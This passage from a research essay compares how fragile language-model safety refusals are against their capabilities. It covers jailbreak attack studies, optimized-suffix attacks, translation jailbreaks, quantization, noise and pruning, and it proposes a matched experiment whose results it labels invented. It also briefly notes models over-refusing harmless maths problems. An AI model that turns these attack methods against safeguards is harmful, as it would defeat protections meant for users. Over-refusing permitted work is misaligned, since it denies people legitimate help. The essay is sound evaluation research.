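Experts judged these attacks, so a mismatched automated judge can't explain their success. Vague policies might explain some of it, although the researchers reviewed the successful prompts for severity. The test shows that the weakness in refusals is real, but it doesn't show whether that weakness is greater than the one in maths, because nobody asked the same forty people to make o1-preview fail at maths.

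Newer models have the same problem. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a panel of judge models rejected most of the apparent successes for some attacks, and confirmed only 15.5% of them for one attack on Claude Opus 4.8. The strictest judge called 20% of the responses harmful, and the most lenient called 66.5% harmful. The panel still confirmed many successes. Across the two attacks tried on all three models, the confirmed success rate was 2.7% for Claude Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Confirmed successes occurred in every category of harm, including child safety, where vague policies are a less plausible explanation.

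Even these three rates do not come from fully matched attackers, because the researchers used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. They also didn't attack the models' maths or coding. No published test yet uses the same adaptive attacker against both a skill and the refusals of a current leading model.

Another possible reason why reasoning does little for refusals is that the decision to refuse usually comes very early. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found this in four open reasoning models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. From a model's internal activity at the start of its reasoning, they could predict with 76% to 88% accuracy whether it would refuse, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed, even when the model seemed to be weighing both sides in the text.

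Ri and colleagues also compared the models with reasoning switched on and off. The usual outcome was the same either way for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Where it changed, three of the models tended to comply more and the fourth tended to refuse more. None improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. If larger models behave similarly, extra reasoning may fail to protect refusals because the model isn't using it to reconsider, even when the rule is clear. That would be a weakness in how models apply safety rules, although a quick decision is sometimes the right one. They did not test maths or clear rules in the same way.

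Ambiguity probably explains much of the contrast between maths and the adaptive attack on harmful requests, because the judge was often marking the answer to a different question. It doesn't explain the successes that expert judges and strict panels confirmed.

### A skill that reasoning did not protect

The contrast also depends on which skill the researchers attack. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on photographs altered slightly to make AI systems misidentify the objects in them. Recognizing an object is a capability, and the right answer is usually clear. Yet even with the most reasoning tested, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, as McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*.

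McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, since a model that can't make out the picture properly has little to reason about. They tested this on 200 altered photographs and their originals, using three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. The models chose among 30 labels, either directly or after reasoning step by step.

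| Adversarial training | Original photos, direct | Original photos, with reasoning | Altered photos, direct | Altered photos, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

When the models used reasoning, the attack reduced the untrained model's accuracy by 37.5 percentage points but did not reduce the heavily trained model's. However, the heavily trained model was 9.5 points less accurate than the untrained one on the original photographs. Using a much larger model did not provide the same protection as this training. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, choosing among 1,000 labels with reasoning, scored 67.5% on the originals and 18.0% on the altered versions.

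This proposal doesn't explain OpenAI's results on harmful requests very well, because the adaptive attacker there wrote ordinary English. But the photographs show that reasoning can fail to protect capabilities as well as safety, even when a task has a clear right answer. If OpenAI had chosen object recognition instead of maths to represent capability, the difference between capability and safety would have looked much smaller.

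### Classification and refusal under one method

Howe and colleagues used the same attack method on six classification tasks and one refusal task. The classification tasks included recognizing spam, judging whether a movie review was positive, and deciding which of two words was longer. The main attack added ten tokens to the end of the text and used the model's parameters to improve them over several rounds.

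The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had handled the item correctly before the attack. They designed two of the tasks so that the added text couldn't change the right answer. In the word-length task, for example, they told the model to ignore everything after the second word. For the other classification tasks, they checked a sample by hand for such changes.

Larger classifiers were only sometimes more robust. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam, one model was more than 50 times larger than another but easier to attack. On word length, size made no clear difference. Refusals, tested on a different family of models, became steadily more robust as model size increased.

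Howe and colleagues think refusals followed a clearer pattern because the models in the refusal test had received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. The classifiers had received no training against attacks at that stage. Even before the attack, the smallest model in the refusal test handled only 56% of the harmful requests safely, compared with 98% for the largest, so many of the smallest model's refusals may have been borderline.

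The attack success rates don't give a fair ranking of the tasks, because the attack ran for ten rounds on some classification tasks and only two on others. The researchers varied the number of rounds to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%, which is sensible for comparing models of different sizes on one task. The study does show that attackers can defeat simple skills nearly every time, and that refusals can improve with model size more consistently than those skills do.

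### Attack cost as a common unit

A tester can measure how much effort an attacker needs to reach the same success rate against each behavior, instead of fixing the effort and comparing success rates. Computer security has long used this idea, calling the effort needed to break a system its "work factor". Ehghaghi and colleagues apply it to jailbreaks. They point out that if an attacker gets ten tries, a model that complies immediately and a model that complies on the tenth try both have an attack success rate of 100%.

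Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer. Running a model once takes about

2*NL*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the number of tokens it processes. The total cost of an attack includes running the target, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of goals reached against the average cost per goal, and read off the cost at which the attacker has reached half the goals.

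Attacks with similar success rates can require very different amounts of compute. Against Qwen2.5 7B, fixed templates reached half the harmful goals with 23 trillion operations per goal, while the attack that used the model's parameters needed 400 trillion. The compute required also varied about fivefold between categories of harm for one model.

Some differences in the compute an attack needs have little to do with robustness. The attack that used the parameters took 20 times as much compute against the 7B model as against the 0.5B model, but most of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times the size. Howe and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing the compute used in an attack by the compute used in the target's original training.

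Ehghaghi and colleagues measured only safety, but a tester could use the same unit for maths. If the tester attacked both behaviors in one model, the model's size would no longer distort the comparison. Response length still would, because a hard maths problem may take thousands of tokens of reasoning while a refusal takes a few dozen. Each attempt to break the maths skill would use more compute even if the skill were no more robust, so the tester should also report the number of attempts.

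McDonald and colleagues have already measured something similar for a skill. They counted how many rounds of adjustment an attacker needed to make a model misname the shape, color or texture of an object. Adding an instruction on how to resist the attack, repeated five times, raised the average from 25 rounds to 63 for the heavily trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for the untrained one.

The effort an attacker needs to reach half the goals can still be a misleading measure. Some attacks never reach half, which leaves the measure undefined, and the ranking can change with the target rate. When another model rewrote the requests, Qwen3-4B was more robust than its safety-trained version at low attacker effort and less robust at high effort. A comparison of maths and refusals could easily show the same reversal, so it should include the whole curve of success rate against effort.

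Howe and colleagues used a much lower target, a 2% success rate, and also measured the computing power used for defense. On the spam task, when the developer doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the computing power to keep the same success rate. Larger models shifted the balance toward the defender. Measuring defense this way would let a tester compare maths and refusals after using equal computing power to protect each, which is probably the best available way to handle unequal training.

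However, measuring an attack by its computing power leaves out human work. The fixed templates seem to take very little effort because the total excludes the many hours people had already spent inventing and sharing them. Attackers of maths have far fewer published tricks to use. Two attackers with equal computing budgets may therefore still be unequal, and a tester could reduce the difference by making both start without any known attacks.

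## Changes nobody aimed: rewording, translation, compression and noise

Many changes to a language model or its input involve no attacker. Two users phrase the same question differently, or a company stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. Nobody makes these changes to cause failures, so a tester can use them to compare safety and capability without needing equally strong attackers for each. If safety behavior is inherently more fragile than capability, rather than just being attacked by more people, it should also degrade more under these changes.

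The comparison can still be unfair. If a developer did nearly all its safety training in English, translation into Finnish may be a small change for maths but a large one for refusals. A tester who tries nine harmless rewordings but reports only the worst result is again, in part, searching for failures.

### Rewording questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewording affects capability in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite questions from four benchmarks, sometimes in a particular tone such as formal, casual or inquisitive. They discarded any rewording that was too close to the original or that either of two automated checks flagged as changing the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models. Each model always gave its most likely response, so random sampling can't explain the differences between wordings.

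GPT-4.1 was one of the strongest models in the study but is well behind today's leading models. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| GPT-4.1 on | Original wording | Average over wordings | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
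| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |

Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points for GPT-4.1 and the other models. All-wordings accuracy, in the last column, was much lower. On MATH-500, the fall from 94.4% to 84.6% amounts to about 14 questions, since the sample had only 152.

Some of the fall on GSM8K probably comes from faulty rewordings. Human annotators checked 380 pairs of GSM8K questions and disagreed with the automated checks on 7.6% of them. A typical question had eight or nine rewordings. If each rewording independently had a 7.6% chance of being faulty, about half the questions would have at least one faulty rewording.

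The results suggest that many of the faults changed the correct answer, though not every fault does. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by between 3 and 7 points for every model, and switching on reasoning hardly reduced the loss. Faulty questions would have this effect because they lower the scores of strong and weak models alike.

Faghih and colleagues also repeated part of the analysis with GPT-5 as an extra check on the rewordings, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 98%. They measured how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings. With the extra check, this mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Bad rewordings may therefore account for a third to a half of the mismatches in the two stronger models, but very few in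 the weaker ones.

The 70.0% is also doubtful because two of the paper's tables disagree. One implies that GPT-4.1's results varied between wordings on about 27% of GSM8K questions, while the other gives 15%. If 15% is right, all-wordings accuracy must be close to 80% or higher.

Weaker models seem to be unstable, even when their average scores don't show it. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original wording as when the researchers took its most common result across wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

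In *Fragile Reasoning*, swapping names and reformatting numbers in 677 GSM8K problems changed between 29% and 45% of answers, depending on which of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters was tested. Accuracy probably fell by less than that, because an answer can also change from wrong to right.

### Rewording and translating harmful requests

Neither study tested refusals. A matching safety experiment would reword plain harmful requests in the same way and count how many a model refuses in every wording. Larsen's experiment on small open models is fairly close, but it repeated each request instead of rewording it. Making each request 20 times instead of once raised the rate of full compliance only from about 6% to 13%.

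Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, solved 85% of GSM8K problems in the original wording but only 52% in every wording. The two studies suggest, but don't establish, that its maths is less stable than its refusals. Rewording a problem is a bigger change than asking the same thing again, some of the rewordings were faulty, and the model started with more failures in maths.

Harmful requests are also harder to reword fairly than maths problems. An inquisitive tone doesn't change the answer to a sum, but it may turn a request for help with a poisoning into a question about how poisons work, which a model should perhaps answer. The attacker in Zaremba and colleagues' experiment made changes like this on purpose, and a rewording program could make them by accident. An automated check might not detect them, because the two versions can ask for the same information while suggesting different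 purposes.

Translation adds a scoring problem to capability tests. In many multiple-choice tests, the tester doesn't have the model write an answer, but counts the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that this scoring method can produce a false difference between languages. They trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so that both were trained on the same facts.

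On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3%. When the models had to write their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, so the multiple-choice gap seems to come from the wording of the listed answers. (The written scores were lower partly because an answer had to match the reference exactly.) Scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase reduced the gaps between models with the same knowledge to less than one point.

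The same thing could happen when a tester examines one model in two languages. If the tester translated a multiple-choice capability test and a refusal test into Spanish, the capability score might fall even though the model knew just as much, and safety would look more robust by comparison. The tester could avoid this by having the model write its answers in both tests.

In safety tests, a model that barely understands a language may neither refuse nor help, so the tester has to count incoherent and irrelevant replies separately. The tester should also choose the languages in advance, because attackers use translation as a jailbreak, and searching for the language with the most failures would turn an unaimed change into an attack. The studies of rewording and translation here measure only capability, so we can't use them to determine whether safety or capability is more robust.

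### Compression

A language model's parameters are numbers that usually take up 16 bits of memory each. Quantization rounds them so that they need fewer bits, often four. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Six of the versions were references, and the other 45 were more heavily compressed.

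In nine of the 45 versions, the quality of the model's ordinary writing stayed about the same or improved while its refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two popular four-bit methods that produced only 11 of the versions. The other 34 used GGUF, a family of formats. Among the 22 GGUF versions with the mildest compression, down to roughly four bits, an AI judge found that the refusal rate never changed by more than 2.7 points.

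Kadadekar asked whether a company can skip safety tests if a compressed model still writes well. The nine counterexamples show that it can't, but they don't show that safety is more fragile than quality. Showing that would also require counting the versions that kept refusing while their quality fell, which the paper does not do. The paper does report that for every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others.

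The quality scores are also a poor measure of capability. Two of the three compare a response with a reference text, so a maths solution with one wrong digit could score almost perfectly. Kadadekar also ran MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those scores would have been much more useful here, but the paper doesn't report them.

The largest falls in refusal may have another cause besides rounding. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68 points while the main quality score rose by 8.5, even though rounding shouldn't make a model write better. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in two others, and the reference versions seem to have been GGUF files. If the programs formatted the prompts differently, that alone could have changed how often the model refused.

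The AI judge also found a smaller loss than the paper's main refusal measure did, at most 51 points for any GPTQ version. Still, a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 90% of responses and overturned none of the nine cases. Refusals probably did fall in most of these versions, though perhaps by less than the main measure showed.

Compression is not entirely neutral between the two behaviors, either. AWQ and GPTQ use a sample of text to decide how to round the model's weights, and they try to keep its calculations on that text close to the original. If the sample contains ordinary text and few refusals, the method protects ordinary skills better. That may help explain why these methods damaged refusals more than the GGUF versions of similar size did. Damage with this cause would be a risk for companies that use these methods, but it would not show that refusals are more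 fragile under a change that favors neither behavior.

### The same changes scored on both behaviors

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare safety and capability more directly in *Aligned but Fragile*, measuring accuracy and harmful compliance on the same altered models. They rounded the models' parameters and, in a harsher version, also the activations, which are the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. They also added random noise to the parameters. They measured capability as average accuracy over 11 standard tasks. To measure safety, they gave the models harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and scored the replies with several judges, including HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard.

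| Model and change | Accuracy | Harmful replies (HarmBench) | Harmful replies (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unaltered | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Parameters in 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Parameters and activations in 4 bits | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| Mild noise | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Strong noise | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2 7B, unaltered | 68.4% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
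| Parameters in 4 bits | 66.2% | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| Parameters and activations in 4 bits | 31.3% | 0.0% | 72.3% |
| Mild noise | 65.0% | 31.4% | 32.7% |
| Strong noise | 59.6% | 24.9% | 39.0% |

Rounding Llama's parameters to four bits gives the best evidence here that safety degrades more than capability. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points, while harmful replies nearly doubled. Safety fell further on all four scales, including log-odds (0.80 against 0.11). That would still be true after correcting accuracy for guessing, even if guessing alone would have scored 40%. The rise in harmful replies is about the same according to both judges in the table, and it is too large to be chance.

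The same rounding did not have a similar effect on Qwen2 7B. Its accuracy fell by about two points, and its harmful replies became slightly less common. Qwen2 started with far more harmful replies than Llama, which might have hidden an effect, but Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2 with extra safety training. That version gave harmful replies to 11.0% of requests before rounding, almost the same rate as unaltered Llama, and 8.7% after. So the models' different starting rates don't explain why rounding affected them differently.

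Extra safety training also made Llama less sensitive to rounding. With that training, rounding raised its harmful replies from 6.7% to 9.0%, a much smaller increase than before, while its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Llama's refusals may therefore be fragile more because of how its developer trained them than because refusals are fragile in general.

The results under noise are less clear. Mild noise lowered Llama's accuracy and safety by about three or four points each. Strong noise lowered its accuracy by 7.8 points, but the measured rise in harmful replies depended on the judge. It was 6.0 points with HarmBench's classifier and 14.0 with Llama Guard. Whether Qwen2 became safer or more dangerous under strong noise also depends on the judge.

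The harshest rounding left Qwen2 barely able to produce language, and the three safety measures evidently score nonsense differently. The HarmBench classifier flagged none of the replies as harmful, Llama Guard flagged 72%, and a third measure, which counts every reply that doesn't open with a standard refusal phrase, gave 100%.

### Noise and the way a test is scored

In a 2026 preprint, Badkur and Dak added random noise to the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and found that some of its capabilities degraded much more than others. At one noise level, the model kept 82.2% of its original score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple instructions that a program can check, but only 45.1% of its score on GSM8K. A tester could therefore make capability look robust or fragile by choosing between these two tests.

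Refusals varied much more between random seeds than the capabilities did. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 67.6% for refusals and less than 13% for the capabilities, so a single noisy copy of a model is a poor guide to what noise usually does to its refusals. The greater variation doesn't mean that refusals fell further on average.

The coefficient also depends on whether one counts refusals or failures to refuse. If refusal rates average 95% with a standard deviation of three points, the same data give a coefficient of 3% for refusals and 60% for failures to refuse. A high coefficient for refusals could come from large swings or from a low average, and only large swings would make the model's safety especially unpredictable.

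Badkur and Dak also found that the result can depend on the scoring method. They added very strong noise to one part of one layer and tested the model on MMLU in two ways. The model kept 47.4% of its score when they compared the probabilities of the listed answers, but only 4.4% when it had to write an answer. In the written test, the scoring program could not find an answer in 93.1% of the responses.

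Even the 47.4% probably overstates how much of the model's ability survived the noise. If the unaltered model scored about 65%, it would have scored about 31% with the noise, only slightly above the 25% it could get by guessing.

This also weakens the evidence from Llama 3 8B. Standard task collections like the one Liu and colleagues used often score a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, while a refusal is always text the model writes. If most of the 11 tasks were scored this way, the study tested capability more leniently than refusal. The scoring method probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because four-bit rounding is mild enough that Llama could still write coherently, but written answers to the same questions would have shown whether it did.

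### Removing parts of a model

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting some of its parameters. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) took four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and removed an eighth to a quarter of the layers, depending on the model. They then measured six abilities, including refusal.

For safety they used XSTest, with 100 unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones, and averaged the refusal rate on the unsafe requests with the rate of answering the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%, so the corrected figures below measure how much of the score above 50% survived. These are the results for two of the models:

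| Share of original score kept | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0% | 0% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 7% | 0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 43% | 20% |
| Safety (XSTest) | 75% | 80% |
| Safety, corrected for the 50% floor | 39% | 37% |

Contrary to the usual claim, all four models kept at most 7% of their maths score, but between 29% and 64% of their safety score after the correction. For Llama 3.2 1B, maths also fell further than safety in percentage points and log-odds. Its failure rate rose by a slightly larger factor for safety, but only because it already got more than half the maths problems wrong, so its maths failures could not double.

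The size of the difference is less certain. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appeared in its first 300 characters. A damaged model's response that starts with an apology and continues with nonsense, or with the help requested, would still count as a refusal. The models are also very small, and losing several layers damages them severely. After losing only one layer, Llama 3.2 1B kept at least 75% of every ability except maths, of which it kept 35%.

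Here too, the result depends on which capability is compared with safety. Dhoka and colleagues ranked the six abilities by how badly pruning damaged them. On average, safety and instruction following were damaged least, and by similar amounts. Comparing refusals only with instruction following would therefore show little difference between safety and capability.

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, pruned LLaVA 1.6 13B, a model that handles images and text, and counted nonsense responses separately from refusals. The unaltered model refused 39% of harmful requests and complied with 61%. After the researchers deleted half of the parameters in the pruned parts, it refused 22%, produced nonsense for another 22%, and complied with 56%.

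Harmful compliance therefore fell even though the model lost 44% of its refusals. General incoherence doesn't explain all of that loss, because refusals also fell from 39% to 28% of the coherent replies. But Elluru and colleagues measured capability on other models, including the smaller LLaVA 1.5 7B, which lost about 12% of its correct answers at the same level of pruning. Because the two losses come from different models, comparing them can't show which behavior is more robust.

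### Why mild and severe damage give different results

Mild rounding caused the clearest loss of safety but left Llama 3 8B nearly as accurate as before. The clearest loss of capability came from removing whole layers. One likely reason is that a refusal can be a single stock sentence, whereas a maths solution may run to a hundred words or more, and one mistake can make it wrong.

If damage gave a model a 2% chance of going wrong at each word, a ten-word refusal would survive 82% of the time, but a 150-word maths solution only 5%. Maths would then collapse first under severe damage, even if the model's grasp of arithmetic were no weaker than its tendency to refuse. Function calls are shorter than maths solutions but have to be exactly right, which may explain why they collapsed too.

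Mild damage to a model may change close decisions even if it rarely spoils a calculation. Whether to refuse is often a close decision, so rounding that makes a model slightly more willing to answer could turn many borderline refusals into harmful compliance. Counting how many harmless requests the model refuses would help test this explanation.

There is little evidence that unaimed changes always damage a separate, fragile safety mechanism. Kadadekar found that rounding distorted the parts of a model most active on harmful requests 1.39 times as much as other parts, but the size of this distortion did not predict which versions would stop refusing. Elluru and colleagues found that pruning the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal did no more harm to refusals than pruning 30 random ones.

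Both kinds of damage can be bad for users, but mild damage is more worrying for safety because the model can lose some of its refusals while keeping almost all of its skill. Its developer would not detect this loss with an ordinary accuracy test.

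## A fair experiment, step by step

A fair experiment would test safety and capability on the same questions, with the same disturbance and the same rule for counting failures. One way to do this is to train a model to refuse maths problems in some situations and solve them in others. The experiment below uses this approach. Its results are invented, but researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

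### Step 1: Use the same questions for both

The tester trains an open model on several thousand school maths problems, each starting with a color. The model learns to refuse problems that start with "red" and solve those that start with "green". The tester then gives the model 400 new problems, once with each color. Colors work better than plain instructions because the model can know their meaning only from training, which is also how models learn most real safety rules.

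Answers to the green problems are checked against an answer key. On the red ones, any attempt at a solution counts as a failure to refuse, so nobody has to judge how harmful a reply is. Gibberish counts as a failure on problems of either color.

The green problems also expose a model that has learned to refuse everything. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless fine-tuning weakens safety, some models refused indiscriminately and so passed every safety measure for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The refusal training also used only one distinct reply in one case and 154 in another, while the training on answers used 1,000, so any difference might have come from the variety of the examples. The tester should therefore write a different refusal for each training problem.

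Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, also made models refuse harmless questions, but to test whether a jailbroken model still gives good answers. The quality of bomb instructions is hard to measure, so they used 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. In one version, they instructed the model in the system prompt to refuse the subject, and in another, they fine-tuned it on examples of refusals. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 70B refused 95.5% of the maths problems. The original model had solved 93.9% of them, so refusal and maths happened to start from nearly the same success rate.

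They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy lost:

tax = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀

Here *A*₀ is the original model's accuracy, and *A*₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after an attack. Some of the eight attacks barely reduced accuracy. Under the most damaging one, the 70B model lost 91% of its accuracy on school maths and got only about 8% of its answers right. Attacks that broke refusals equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

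The refusal training doesn't explain the loss, because the most direct ways of undoing the refusals barely reduced accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B also did about as well on social science and humanities questions after learning to refuse maths (84.6%) as before (83.6%). Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses in larger and smaller models, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that the loss is much smaller in more capable models.

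This design is close to what a fair comparison needs, but it includes only attacks on refusals, not attacks on maths accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues also measured accuracy only on problems where refusal had failed, which may be easier or harder than the rest. In the color experiment, the tester measures accuracy on all 400 green problems, and some attackers try to cause wrong answers.

Nikolić and colleagues' last method used a model's real safety training. They had GPT-4o reword maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, keeping the numbers and answers the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of this set, called EvilMath. The rewording itself could also stop a model from solving a problem. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the ordinary problems but only 52.0% of a matching set about unicorns and magic potions, called UnicornMath. The researchers therefore kept a problem only if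 the model being tested could solve the unicorn version. Attacks lowered Claude's accuracy by up to 26% compared with UnicornMath.

A tester could use EvilMath and UnicornMath in place of the red and green problems. However, solving an arithmetic problem about bombs doesn't help anyone build one, so a model that refuses is over-refusing. A better-trained model might answer, and the test would count that as a safety failure.

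### Step 2: Add a harmless rule

If refusals fall faster than maths, the cause may be how the model learned each one, rather than anything specific to safety. It learned maths from enormous amounts of text, but learned refusals recently from a few thousand examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety after fine-tuning as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on something new. On that view, a harmless habit learned in the same way as refusals should be just as fragile.

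The experiment therefore needs a third color. The model learns to respond to "blue" by solving the problem and putting its final answer in a box. The tester checks only whether the box appears, not whether the answer is correct. The model should get as many examples of boxed answers as of refusals, with equally varied wording, and should follow both rules equally often before any disturbance.

Small training details can change how widely a model applies such a rule. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to box its answers to maths questions. When asked about other subjects, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer came with a sentence stating the rule, it boxed 94.5%. With an irrelevant sentence instead, it boxed 62.5%, which they could not explain. The examples for red and blue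 should therefore follow the same template, and the test problems should resemble the training problems.

Some evidence suggests that rules unrelated to harm also break easily. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), GPT-4o mini followed one group of simple rules 94.0% of the time when users wrote ordinary messages and 70.0% of the time when users tried to make it break them. A researcher commenting on *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* reports that, in most of the Chinese models they examined, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions got past the censorship training about as well as fine-tuning for honesty did. Neither result includes a matched set of safety refusals, so they don't show which kind of rule is more fragile.

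### Step 3: Apply the disturbance at several strengths

In this example, the disturbance is text written by an attacking model, which may add up to 100 words around each problem but can't change the problem or its color. The text is meant to make the tested model solve the problem when the color is red, fail to solve it when the color is green, and answer without a box when the color is blue. At strength 0, the tester adds 100 words of neutral text instead. At strengths 1, 2 and 3, the attacker may revise its text 10, 20 or 40 times.

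The attacker makes these revisions on a practice copy of the problem with different numbers. The tester then tries the final text once on the real problem. This gives all three behaviors the same budget and number of attempts, and it stops the attacker from retrying a test problem until the model errs by chance. People should still check a sample of the texts to make sure they don't change the problems' correct answers.

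These are the invented results:

| Strength | Solves (green) | Refuses (red) | Uses a box (blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 87% | 76% | 79% |
| 3 | 81% | 56% | 63% |

The tester should also try each text on the other two colors. If text aimed at refusals also makes the model worse at maths, it may simply be confusing the model. The tester should then repeat the whole experiment with untargeted changes, such as rounding the parameters or adding noise to them.

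### Step 4: Fit one model to the results

A logistic regression can summarize the green and red columns:

logit *P* = *α*ᵢ + *b*·*s* + *c*·*t* + *d*·(*s* × *t*)

*P* is the chance of the intended behavior, and logit *P* is its log-odds. The strength *s* runs from 0 to 3, and the task *t* is 0 for solving and 1 for refusing. Each problem *i* has its own starting level, *α*ᵢ, because some problems are harder than others. A fuller model would give each problem a separate level for each task, since a problem that is hard to solve may be easy to refuse.

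The coefficient *b* is the effect of one step of strength on solving, and *c* is the difference between the tasks before any disturbance. The asymmetry is *d*, the extra effect of each step on refusing. If every problem is equally hard, the table corresponds to *α* = 2.94, *b* = −0.5, *c* = 0 and *d* = −0.4. At strength 2, for example, the log-odds of refusing are

2.94 + 2(−0.5) + 2(−0.4) = 1.14

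which is a refusal rate of 76%. Each step multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.6 for solving and 2.5 for refusing. If *d* were zero, the red column would match the green one.

Adding the blue problems gives a similar coefficient of −0.3 for boxes. Three quarters of the gap between refusals and maths therefore also occurs with a harmless rule, and only 0.1 per step is specific to refusals.

Researchers already use this kind of analysis on language models. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret "if" sentences. Its analysis gave each item and each participant a separate starting level. The experimental prompts lowered the models' log-odds of a correct answer by 3.19 more than they lowered people's.

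The formula assumes that each step of strength has the same effect on the log-odds. If refusals hold steady and then collapse at strength 3, a single *d* will describe them badly, so the report should also include the raw rates. The tester should count refusals and wrong answers on green problems separately, because a disturbance that makes the model more cautious will preserve refusals on red problems but cause refusals on green ones. Maths will then look fragile even though the model can still do it. Something like this probably happened when Claude Opus 4.6 refused scrambled maths problems.

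With 400 problems for each color and strength, or 4,800 responses in total, the 95% interval for *d* would run from about −0.6 to −0.2. About 210 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting a true *d* of −0.4, and about 3,000 would give the same chance of detecting the difference of 0.1 between refusals and boxes. These rough figures treat all responses as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to plan and analyze such tests more carefully.

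More problems won't help if the results depend on the training run. Suppose the tester trains five copies of the model and *d* varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.3. That alone gives the average *d* a standard error of 0.13, more than the 0.10 that comes from testing one copy on 400 problems. Training more copies would then be a better use of money than writing more problems.

### Step 5: Say in advance what would count

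Before the experiment, the tester should say how large a difference in the rate of decline matters. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 per step. The tester concludes that one behavior falls faster than another if the estimated difference is at least 0.2 and its 95% interval excludes zero, and that the two are similar if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Any other result is unresolved.

| Result | What it supports |
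|---|---|
| Refusals fall faster than both maths and boxes | Refusals are unusually fragile |
| Refusals and boxes are similar, and both fall faster than maths | Recently trained habits are fragile in general |
| All three are similar | There is no asymmetry |
| Maths falls faster than refusals | The usual claim is backwards |

In the invented example, refusals and boxes both fall faster than maths. The interval for the difference between refusals and boxes runs from about −0.3 to 0.1, so the experiment can't show which of the two falls faster. If the estimate stayed at −0.1, showing that they are similar would take about 1,500 problems for each color and strength.

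The tester should also list the disturbances in advance and say how many must support the general claim. A reasonable rule is to require support from most of them, including at least one untargeted disturbance. This is part of stating the estimand, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for attack success rates.

### The closest published experiments

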